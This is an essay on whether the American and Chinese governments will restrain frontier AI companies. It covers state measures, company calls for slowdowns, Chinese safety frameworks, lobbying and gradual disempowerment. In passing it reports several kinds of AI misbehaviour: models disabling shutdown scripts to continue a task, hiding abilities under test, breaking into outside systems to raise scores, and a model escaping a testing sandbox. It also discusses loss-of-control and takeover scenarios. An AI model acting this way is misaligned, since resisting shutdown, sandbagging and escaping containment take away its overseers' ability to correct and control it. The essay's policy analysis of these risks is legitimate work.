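The table below sorts these measures by level of control and by the government's main aim. The aims are judgements based on what officials said and did, and several measures had more than one.

| Measure | Level of control | Main aim | Restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in Intel, August 2025 | Ownership (partial) | Revenue and industrial strength | No |
| Share of Nvidia's and AMD's China sales, August 2025 | Command (licence condition) | Revenue | No; it permitted sales |
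| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, February 2026 | Command | Obedience | No |
| Supply-chain designations, February and March | Command | Obedience | No |
| Executive order, 2 June | Oversight (voluntary) | Safety, mainly against cyberattacks | No |
| Export directive, 12 to 30 June | Command | Secrecy | Yes, on release |
| Staged release by a second developer, 26 June | Oversight (at the government's request) | Secrecy and safety | Yes, briefly, on release |
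| White House accord, 29 September | Oversight (voluntary) | Safety | No |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Oversight | Safety | Not so far |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Oversight (coordination) | Unclear | No |

Both cases of restraint came in the same month and concerned the release of models with strong hacking abilities. The government did not try to limit training in either case. It used its coercive powers when a company disobeyed or when foreigners might get hold of a capability. It relied on voluntary promises and an inquiry to address the danger that developers might lose control of their own systems. This counts against the optimistic argument, which depends on officials using their strongest powers against loss of control, the danger that gives the most direct reason for delay.

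The measures aimed at safety could still lead to restraint later. Officials need to know what a dangerous model can do before they can decide to stop it, and the June order, the auditors and the inquiry should all give them more information. The administration also issued the export directive only ten days after the voluntary scheme, which shows how quickly it can move to binding orders. But the directive's legal authority is doubtful, and export law is much better suited to restricting a model's foreign users than to stopping a training run inside an American data centre.

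### The companies ask for limits

By the end of November, the developers were asking for more restraint than the government had imposed. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for federal legislation, and InfoCom summarises its five rules. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model, using it internally and releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. The fifth rule would tie progress in capabilities to progress in safety measures, and the government could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain thresholds without matching safeguards.

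In June, Amodei had asked for the government to have power over the release of AI models. Power over training goes much further, and it would fill the largest gap in the table above. It would also address the fear of an uncontrollable machine, because the waiting period is meant to stop AI systems from improving themselves faster than people can follow.

Anthropic has tried some of this on its own. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment (how well it does what its makers intend) and the protection of its parameters. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. The company also plans to test a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model in research on future ones, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The shorter period is understandable,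 since a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors. According to The Business Times, Amodei said that even six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay a few hours later. They argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They said even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Musk and Tegmark had hoped governments would have a similar fear, and now makers of the technology were expressing it.

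Amodei's proposals could serve Anthropic's interests, since large companies often welcome rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet, and Anthropic had gone public only two weeks earlier. But the proposals would also burden the company. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules, and he would let individual states pass stricter ones. A company mainly seeking protection would have asked for the opposite on both points.

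The appeals complicate the argument about state power. In Thompson and Smith's version, governments move to restrain ambitious companies, but in late 2026 two of the most powerful developers were asking the government to take on a power it had not sought. One might expect an official who wants to keep power to accept such an offer. Trump has instead cited the risk that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules.

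Amodei also wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to end Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, so that American developers keep their lead and can be more careful. The United States could then slow down without any promise from Beijing, provided that its export controls worked. This plan is therefore closer to Aschenbrenner's idea of using some of the lead for safety than to Tegmark's hope that both governments will hold back for their own reasons. But in a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

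Some members of Congress want to go further than he does. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. The Business Times judges that safety legislation has become more likely since the Democrats' sweeping victories in the midterm elections and the growth of public concern. However, the AI measures closest to becoming law are three export-control bills that Amodei supports. Lawmakers are negotiating to add them to the defence legislation that Congress must pass before the end of the year. The bills include closer tracking of the Nvidia chips that American companies sell abroad.

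## How China's party-state controls its AI companies

The argument that states will restrain AI companies to protect their own power looks strongest in China, where the Communist Party expects to govern indefinitely and its leaders face fewer legal obstacles than an American president. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases, but a Chinese developer cannot count on a judge to reverse an order, because Chinese courts answer to the Party. Few people doubt that the Party has the motive and the means to restrain AI companies. It is less clear whether its leaders see advanced AI as a threat to their rule, and whether they would respond to such a threat by slowing development or by directing it more closely.

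### The crackdown on Ant Group and other technology firms

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. He was about to list Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, in what would have been the largest share sale in history, worth more than $34 billion. Regulators summoned him, and on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale. The authorities then made Ant reorganise under the central bank's supervision, and in early 2023 Ma gave up control of the company.

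After targeting Ant, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York, according to the Carnegie Endowment. State bodies acquired seats on some companies' boards. The government also wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars.

The episode shows that the Party will accept economic losses to limit private power. Alibaba's shares lost more than half their value in the two years after Ma's speech. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that Chinese founders learned to know their place. She observes that American executives publish plans for the future of civilisation, while Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews and the head of the robot maker Unitree tells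 every interviewer that he builds humanoids because it makes money. Wang slightly overstates the case when she says that Ma disappeared from public view for five years, since Xi Jinping included him in a meeting with business leaders in February 2025, but most Chinese entrepreneurs probably understood the warning.

The regulators also had a financial reason to stop Ant. It arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses in a downturn. The Party acted when it thought China could withstand any harm to growth or to progress in AI. The economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021, and according to Carnegie many in the Party believed the country had matched or even overtaken the United States in important areas of AI.

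The campaign reduced the companies' power over money, data and users, but they kept building AI, and Alibaba is now one of China's frontier developers. Thompson and Smith worry about a private company strong enough to defy the state. The Party had already dealt with that danger by the time powerful chatbots arrived, so it had less need to slow AI down to prevent it.

### What a company must do before it releases a chatbot

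The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote its first AI rules during the crackdown. Since 2022, companies have had to tell the government how their recommendation algorithms work, including those that choose videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They must also report changes to the technology, and regulators most closely examine the apps they think most influence public opinion, The Star reports. Since January 2023, another regulation has required companies to label AI-generated media and register the real names of people who use deepfake services. Some of these provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce, but officials learned from the filings how such systems worked and which interventions were feasible.

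In April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or video. The draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, and to use data that reflected "core socialist values". Complying would have delayed them by months, because even Chinese models were trained on sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which contain material that China censors. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, and technology companies, particularly Baidu, quietly lobbied for changes too. The final version, the Interim Measures of July 2023, required companies to keep a model's output within the censors' limits only if the general public could use the model.

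Under the Interim Measures, a company whose chatbot could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC before launch. TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, set out what the assessment should contain. Its 2024 requirements list 31 risks, beginning with content that violates core socialist values. A developer must assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permissible ones, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

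The CAC also sends specialist teams to audit companies, and according to Carnegie, they focus heavily on how models answer politically sensitive questions. The regulator accepted filings for 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. But when the developer Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, it warned investors about the burden of complying with at least half a dozen AI regulations and said it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant.

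Regulators also care about user data. In September 2026 the CAC was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

These tests show very little about whether people could stop a model that acted against their intentions. A system could give the approved answer to every question about Tiananmen and still resist being switched off. Scott Singer of Carnegie told The New York Times that California's AI law makes companies plan for a system that exceeds human control or causes a large number of deaths, while China's rules concentrate on information control and data protection. Chinese companies also have to file only for models they release to the public, so a laboratory can train a far more capable model and use it internally to build the next one without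 filing anything. Many researchers expect control to fail first during this kind of internal use.

Official testing has begun to widen. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, updated a benchmark that had covered content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. The new version puts significantly more emphasis on the dangers of frontier models, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI. The academy does not license models, however, so a poor score alone does not keep a model off the market.

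Regulators have restricted AI products when they saw people being harmed. After three university students died in March 2025 in a Xiaomi car using its assisted-driving mode, officials slowed approvals for autonomous driving, even though carmakers were already preparing for mass production. In July 2026, new rules took effect for AI services that simulate human companionship. The draft banned companies from designing chatbots to replace social interaction and required them to watch for signs that users might hurt themselves. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents as the deadline approached. Beijing can evidently make large developers withdraw a popular product, but in both cases it was protecting customers from a product already in use, and developers could still train stronger models.

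### Looser rules when China falls behind

The softening of the 2023 draft is part of a longer pattern. Carnegie divides the cycles of loosening and tightening since 2017 into four eras, which changed with leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy.

| Era | Conditions | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5 per cent; a sense that China had to catch up | Heavy state investment, minimal regulation |
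| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Strong rebound in growth; confidence in Chinese AI | Action against technology firms; first algorithm rules |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | ChatGPT, American chip controls, weak growth | Softer generative AI rules; delay to a general AI law |
| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | DeepSeek's success, but a weak economy | More AI in industry; signs of tighter control |

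The sharpest turn came in late 2022, when ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind just as its economy was slowing. Growth dropped to 3.1 per cent that year, youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent the following June, and people protested in the streets against Covid lockdowns. A slogan from Party circles captures the official mood: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The legal scholar Zhang Linghan used it as the title of an analysis of the new rules. The CAC lost influence over AI to the economic planning ministry, which signed the final rules second. The order of signatures indicates rank in Chinese government.

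Carnegie's account fits the history well, but it was made in hindsight and rests on only three turning points. The present era is also the first in which the two conditions point in opposite directions, so the pattern gives no clear forecast. Even so, it counts against the optimistic argument. When Chinese leaders had to choose between controlling AI and catching up, they gave up some control, even over political speech, which they guard more closely than almost anything else. They would probably be at least as reluctant to hold back development because of a danger that has not yet appeared.

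Amodei wants Washington to keep China behind by denying it chips, so that American developers have time to be careful. But if Carnegie is right, China will regulate its own developers less when it feels it is losing ground.

### Party cells, passports and foreign money

Much of the Party's influence over companies does not depend on AI rules. Any organisation with three or more Party members is supposed to form a Party cell, and company law requires firms to provide for its activities. In large technology firms, the Party committee lets officials learn what managers are planning and make their wishes known without issuing a formal order. The state has also bought very small stakes that carry unusual powers and matter more for oversight and command than for ownership. In 2021 a fund linked to the CAC took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of the three seats on its board.

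Since DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, the authorities have paid particular attention to the people who know how to build advanced models. Carnegie cites reports that officials in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, screened investors before letting them meet its managers and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets.

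By May 2026, government agencies were requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long restricted nuclear scientists and managers of state companies in this way, but rarely private employees. In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short holidays. New State Council rules, in force from 15 September, expressly let officials stop anyone from leaving who might endanger the country's industrial or technological security (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). Observers cited in that report suspect that officials want to prevent whole families from fleeing.

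Foreign buyers face similar treatment. The American company Meta bought the AI agent company Manus for $2 billion after Manus had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the deal and barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during its investigation. It then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms. In the summer, officials discussed making the theft or leaking of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may fund start-ups, according to a Reuters report described in China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*. By the end of October, China had new export controls on AI. Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China* that these would not end the publication of open-weight models.

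Like the American directive that shut foreigners out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, these measures were meant to keep a valuable capability away from rivals. Beijing was guarding its technology in order to catch up with the United States, so the travel curbs are strong evidence that it controls its AI companies but no evidence that it is willing to hold back AI development. They may still slow Chinese AI a little. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may go abroad early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to put on the list.

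### What officials have written about loss of control

Chinese officials write about the risk of AI escaping human control. TC260 has published three editions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, one each September since 2024. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the idea through them. In the 2024 edition, the committee said it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In Framework 2.0, the 2025 edition, it added that this might follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

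In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis of Framework 2.0, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Chinese officials use "loss of control" loosely in some of the passages they quote. One passage concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", which means that people might learn to make such weapons. A government can respond to that danger with secrecy. The framework also covers jobs, fertility, education and the stability of the "traditional social order", so power-seeking AI is one of its many concerns.

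The 2026 edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, is more concrete. The committee observes that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and asks whether people will be able to foresee and control the technology's pace and direction. It describes reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to carry on with a task, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 wants AI to remain under human control at all times, but it also calls promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance and recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under supervision.

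The framework is guidance with no legal force of its own. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. He thinks businesses will also follow it to win customers' trust.

Binding rules may follow for AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and to leave final decisions with users. They named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, and Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, told Reuters it would be the world's first, according to The Standard of Hong Kong. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass their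 test environments and attack real systems. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had got out of a British government testing sandbox the month before.

### Whether leaders fear for the Party

Xi Jinping warned of AI's unprecedented risks at a Politburo study session in 2025, and at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 he said that AI should "always remain under human control". Almost any government could endorse that phrase, including one that was racing to build superintelligence and trusted its own engineers to keep it under control. Xi would have a strong reason to hold AI back if he believed it might one day overrule the Party, but the phrase does not commit him to that belief.

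The Chinese word for "controllable" is also ambiguous. For years, officials have used "secure and controllable" to describe equipment that a foreign supplier could not sabotage or cut off. TC260's Framework 3.0 still treats foreign export controls as an AI safety risk, in the same part of the document as models that resist shutdown. An official who promises controllable AI may therefore mean AI that foreign suppliers such as Nvidia cannot disrupt.

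The Ministry of State Security may be the part of China's government most likely to fear AI as a threat to the regime. On 13 September its head, Chen Yixin, published an article calling for stronger AI security in general, but Reuters reports that the danger he identified came from two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which he wrote could put China's critical infrastructure at risk. A government with that fear has reason to want equally good models of its own.

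Analysts who follow Beijing closely describe loss of control as one of its several concerns. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That ranking predates the agent break-ins of summer 2026. On the Sinica Podcast, the consultancy Trivium China described a state trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models, alarming questions about cybersecurity, and controllability.

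The texts suggest that the official language is more than a slogan. The warnings have grown more detailed each year, and regulators do not usually draft mandatory standards for dangers they consider imaginary. Nothing in the public record indicates that leaders connect an uncontrollable AI with the fall of the Party, and the passages that Reuters quotes concern humanity in general. This is only weak evidence that leaders do not make the connection, because the Party would be unlikely to publish a fear of its own overthrow. Its actions are more informative, and none of the measures described above limits how powerful a model a Chinese company may train.

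### A quiet debate

Two of the Chinese scholars best known abroad take loss of control very seriously. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, and Zeng Yi runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Both signed a statement calling for a halt to superintelligence, as did Tegmark. In spring 2026, both joined him by video at a discussion Senator Bernie Sanders held in Washington. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript.

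Zeng told Sanders that nobody has scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. He doubts that anyone can prove an AI system completely safe, for reasons related to the limits Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing found in mathematics. He therefore wants developers to get as close as they can before going further. He does not oppose powerful AI itself and hopes for a version that is "super altruistic". But he said that handing decisions to AI is an easy way to lose control of it, and that people may not notice the danger in time because the systems work so fast.

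Xue focused more on how China governs AI at present, which he described as an "agile" approach. Officials act quickly with imperfect rules, revise them later, work with companies to find risks, and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. He disputed that the United States and China are in a race, since a company from anywhere might overturn the market, and suggested the two countries could work together on safety because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

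Both men served on the committee that drew up China's AI governance principles, but their influence on present policy is harder to judge. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers Framework 2.0, found that much of the academic debate seemed to have little effect on policymakers. Scholars did help to change the generative AI rules in 2023, but they were asking for looser rules when the leadership wanted growth. Scholars who appeal for a stop to superintelligence would be asking the leadership to give something up.

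Wang warns against judging the mood in China by what people say in public. In a KPMG survey she cites, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. She attributes much of this calm to "control, not consent". Censors have removed articles asking whether China is becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised facial recognition and a planned national digital identity, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Since Xi took power, the authorities have also crushed most of the independent unions, lawyers and campaign groups that might have turned private worries into public pressure.

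Wang concedes that some criticism gets through, especially about job losses and scams, and the survey may partly reflect real enthusiasm. Even so, restraint in China depends almost entirely on what a few leaders believe, whereas in the United States frightened voters and departing researchers can push a reluctant government towards it. China's leaders could limit AI faster than Washington could, but if they misjudge the danger, nobody outside the system can make them reconsider. Wang adds that the Party counts its own security as part of "AI safety", so American negotiators who agree to cooperate on safety may find that the term includes censorship.

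### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow their development of the technology, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. Musk and Tegmark had hoped that Chinese leaders feared superintelligence, and these appeals gave those leaders an opportunity to say so. The Global Times, a Party newspaper, instead accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily called the appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reports. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

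On the same day, TC260 published Framework 3.0, with its warning about self-improving AI. Guo sounded different the next day. Asked again about the slowdown and how China judged the risks, he said governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI from getting out of control and cited the new framework, but he did not endorse a slowdown. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also quotes him as preferring a worldwide system under the United Nations.

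Beijing objected largely to who was making the proposal. China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before it announces the guest list, and remarked that a global framework without China is "not quite global". Even a Chinese leader who feared superintelligence might distrust a pause designed by the leading companies. Still, an American slowdown would have had no downside for China. It would have given Chinese developers time to catch up and made an American loss of control less likely. The sixth step of the optimistic argument is that each government gains when the other restrains its developers. Officials in Beijing either did not see that gain or did not trust the offer enough to welcome it.

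In December 2024, Kendra Schaefer predicted that China would pursue AGI while restricting what it may do at home, and her prediction has held up well so far. Since then, Beijing has urged hospitals, factories and local governments to adopt AI, kept its best engineers from leaving, and tightened the rules for companion chatbots. Tegmark, by contrast, had expected that the Party's wish to stay in control would be enough to keep it from building AGI.

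Schaefer's comparison with the internet may even understate her case, because chatbots are probably easier to censor than social media. Carnegie points out that a chatbot that says something forbidden about Taiwan says it to one user, whereas a viral post reaches millions. The Party therefore has less reason to fear that AI will spread forbidden opinions than it had with the internet, so one of the more obvious political motives for restraint is weaker than it looks.

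The comparison is weaker for AI that might not obey its censors. Chinese regulators now describe models that have rewritten the script meant to shut them down, which no website ever did. Tegmark could reply that the Party has not yet faced the threat he has in mind and will behave differently when it does. The mandatory standard for AI agents may give an early indication of whether it will. If the standard covers systems that developers use internally, Beijing will have begun to regulate a stage of development that its present rules leave almost entirely to companies.

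## Why a government that wants to keep power may still fail to control AI

Washington and Beijing have both forced AI companies to obey orders, but neither has limited how capable a model a company may train. Leaders who want to keep power may still not set such a limit. They may fear a foreign rival more than their own companies, need those companies too much to hurt them, or notice the danger too late. Some may want powerful AI to use against their own courts or generals. Even a company that obeys every order may be unable to control its AI systems.

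### Fear of a rival can outweigh fear of the companies

Slowing a developer at home makes it less likely that the company or its AI will one day defy the state, but more likely that a rival state will build the same technology first. An official who considers the foreign danger larger or more immediate will let developers hurry because he wants to keep power.

President Trump has played down the need to check AI development since Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. When a reporter asked him the next day whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative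 forces". In a phone call broadcast at a conference that month, he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

Xi's visit to Washington later in September did not change Trump's position. The two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but on the day they announced it Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 8 November, he said he did not mind guardrails but did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he would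 not allow anything to "control and stifle SI", his administration's term for AI. Reports differ on whether he rejected "globalist" regulation (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026), which would leave room for national rules, or "robust" regulation (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*), which would also rule out strict national ones.

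Trump's interviewer, Ross Douthat, asked whether racing China made the risk from AI worth taking or whether he thought the risk was not real. Trump answered that it was "not nearly as real" as people say, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). His statements therefore do not quite show that he has weighed two serious dangers and decided that China is the worse one. A leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated might change his mind after a bad accident, but one who already believed in the danger and had chosen to race anyway would be harder to persuade.

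Trump also told Douthat that China has no guardrails. He is wrong about public chatbots, which China does regulate, but closer to the truth about the AI race, because China's rules don't limit how capable a model can be. Chinese leaders appear to share his view of the race. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* that Beijing sees AI as a race and as "a power maximiser".

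There is some evidence that fear of China has not made the US government passive about AI. After his party's defeat in the midterm elections, Trump said he was ready to work with Democrats on safeguards. He also told Douthat that the Justice Department had once warned the head of a big AI company to "get ready to go to jail", and that the executive then changed course completely. Trump would not name the executive or explain the offence, so the story is weak evidence. Even if it is true, it shows only that the administration was willing to threaten one developer during the race, not that it would make every developer slow down.

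A comfortable lead would also make it easier for a government to be cautious. Trump said China was a year behind, but the lead looks much smaller on some measures. MyJoyOnline cites Stanford researchers who found that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. While the two countries are this close, officials in either one can argue that any delay would make them lose the race.

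### Governments come to depend on the companies

A government has less power over a company it cannot easily do without. The Pentagon's six-month phase-out of Claude showed that it already depended on AI, but because it could turn to other suppliers, it depended more on the industry than on any one firm. A government in that position can punish a single developer, but it would hurt itself by holding back all of them at once.

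Much of America's economic expansion now relies on the growth and expected profits of AI companies, MyJoyOnline reports. A rule that slowed every frontier developer could therefore hurt share prices, investment and eventually tax revenue, and voters would feel the effects well before they saw any benefit from preventing a catastrophe. The companies also gain from the rivalry with China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the idea of an arms race is a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government support and makes any restraint on them look unpatriotic.

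Business Standard describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as having had an outsized role in the White House's approach to China and AI. But his influence did not protect the industry from regulation, as the Commerce Department tightened its rules on access to advanced chips abroad.

The industry also spends money on elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour faster deployment of AI and oppose AI rules that differ from state to state.

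By 20 October, Leading the Future had spent about $26 million on the primaries and $8 million on the general election, according to CNBC figures cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Groups that want stronger safeguards had spent more in total, with $32.1 million on the primaries and $6.9 million on the general election. CNBC put the overall total at about $78.5 million, slightly more than the sum of these figures. Newsweek counted only pro-AI groups and found that they had spent over $29 million, of which $18.5 million supported Republicans and $11 million Democrats (Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*). That count leaves out non-profit groups that do not have to name their donors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that Leading the Future had also routed more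 than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

AI companies funded both sides of a Democratic primary in New York. A committee in the Leading the Future network spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who had written a state AI safety law, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost with 35 per cent of the vote to the winner's 39. Treating the industry as a single lobby against regulation is therefore misleading, but a developer that funds pro-regulation candidates is also trying to influence the officials who will regulate it.

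The general election went badly for opponents of regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. The results are weak evidence of what the money can achieve, because Republicans did badly across the country and very little of the spending went to close races. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, thinks the money was partly meant to intimidate lawmakers out of taking up AI safety. It could do that even if every favoured candidate lost. Still, the election gave politicians a reason to defy the companies, and 52 per cent of registered voters in a CNBC survey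 wanted developers to pause advanced AI until Congress had passed rules.

### Governments may notice too late, or lose power gradually

Officials who are willing to act may still wait for proof of danger. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) considered significant safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. Waiting is reasonable if a government can survive the first major incident and learn from it, but it is a poor plan against an AI system that could disable the government's ability to respond.

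*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system staging a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. For example, the American economy needs workers, who receive about 60 per cent of national income, a share that has stayed roughly constant for over a century, and spend most of it on things they want. This second kind of influence, they argue, is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

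A state depends on its people. It taxes their work, so it benefits from educating them and keeping them productive. It relies on soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and on judges and officials, who use discretion in applying the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make the state less dependent on people in each of these ways. If machines did most of the work, governments would rely on taxes on AI profits. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could replace people who might disobey, and a legal system written and interpreted largely by AI might become too complex for citizens to use.

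The nearest historical parallel is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from oil or a similar resource. Such a government needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to give them a say, and it can use the resource income to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

Governments would have good reasons to take each step. AI officials would be cheaper and faster than human ones, and a country that refused to use them might fall behind its rivals. Rulers would also want them because AI systems, "if successfully controlled, do not form independent power bases". In the milder outcome, elections continue but matter less, because politicians rely on AI for advice, drafting laws and even knowing what the law is. In the more extreme outcome, the state pursues its own survival and treats its citizens as a nuisance.

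A ruler who wants to keep power would see no reason to resist handing the state's work to AI step by step, which is a serious difficulty for the optimistic argument. Each step would strengthen his government against its opponents, and citizens would lose influence first. He would begin to lose control only when his officials could no longer understand or overrule the systems that ran the state. By then he might have dismissed the people who could have taken over the work.

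The evidence for this account is mostly analogy. No government has yet stopped needing its people, and AI, unlike oil, can give advice and draft laws. Rulers of rentier states also seem to guard the source of their income closely. Many of these states nationalised their oil industries, so a government that depended on AI for its income might tighten its control over the developers, although it would then have even less reason to slow them down.

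*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI and a steady decline in human influence. But a slow decline gives people time to object, and American voters have begun to do so while they still have jobs and votes. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, making it harder for people who have lost economic power to use their political power. So far, the midterm results support the objection more than the reply, but AI has replaced only a small part of human work, and voters may have less influence later.

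### A leader may want AI for himself

A president or party leader may consider his own parliament, courts or army the main obstacles to his power, and AI could help him get rid of them. The optimistic argument leaves out such conflicts because it treats the state as if it had a single will.

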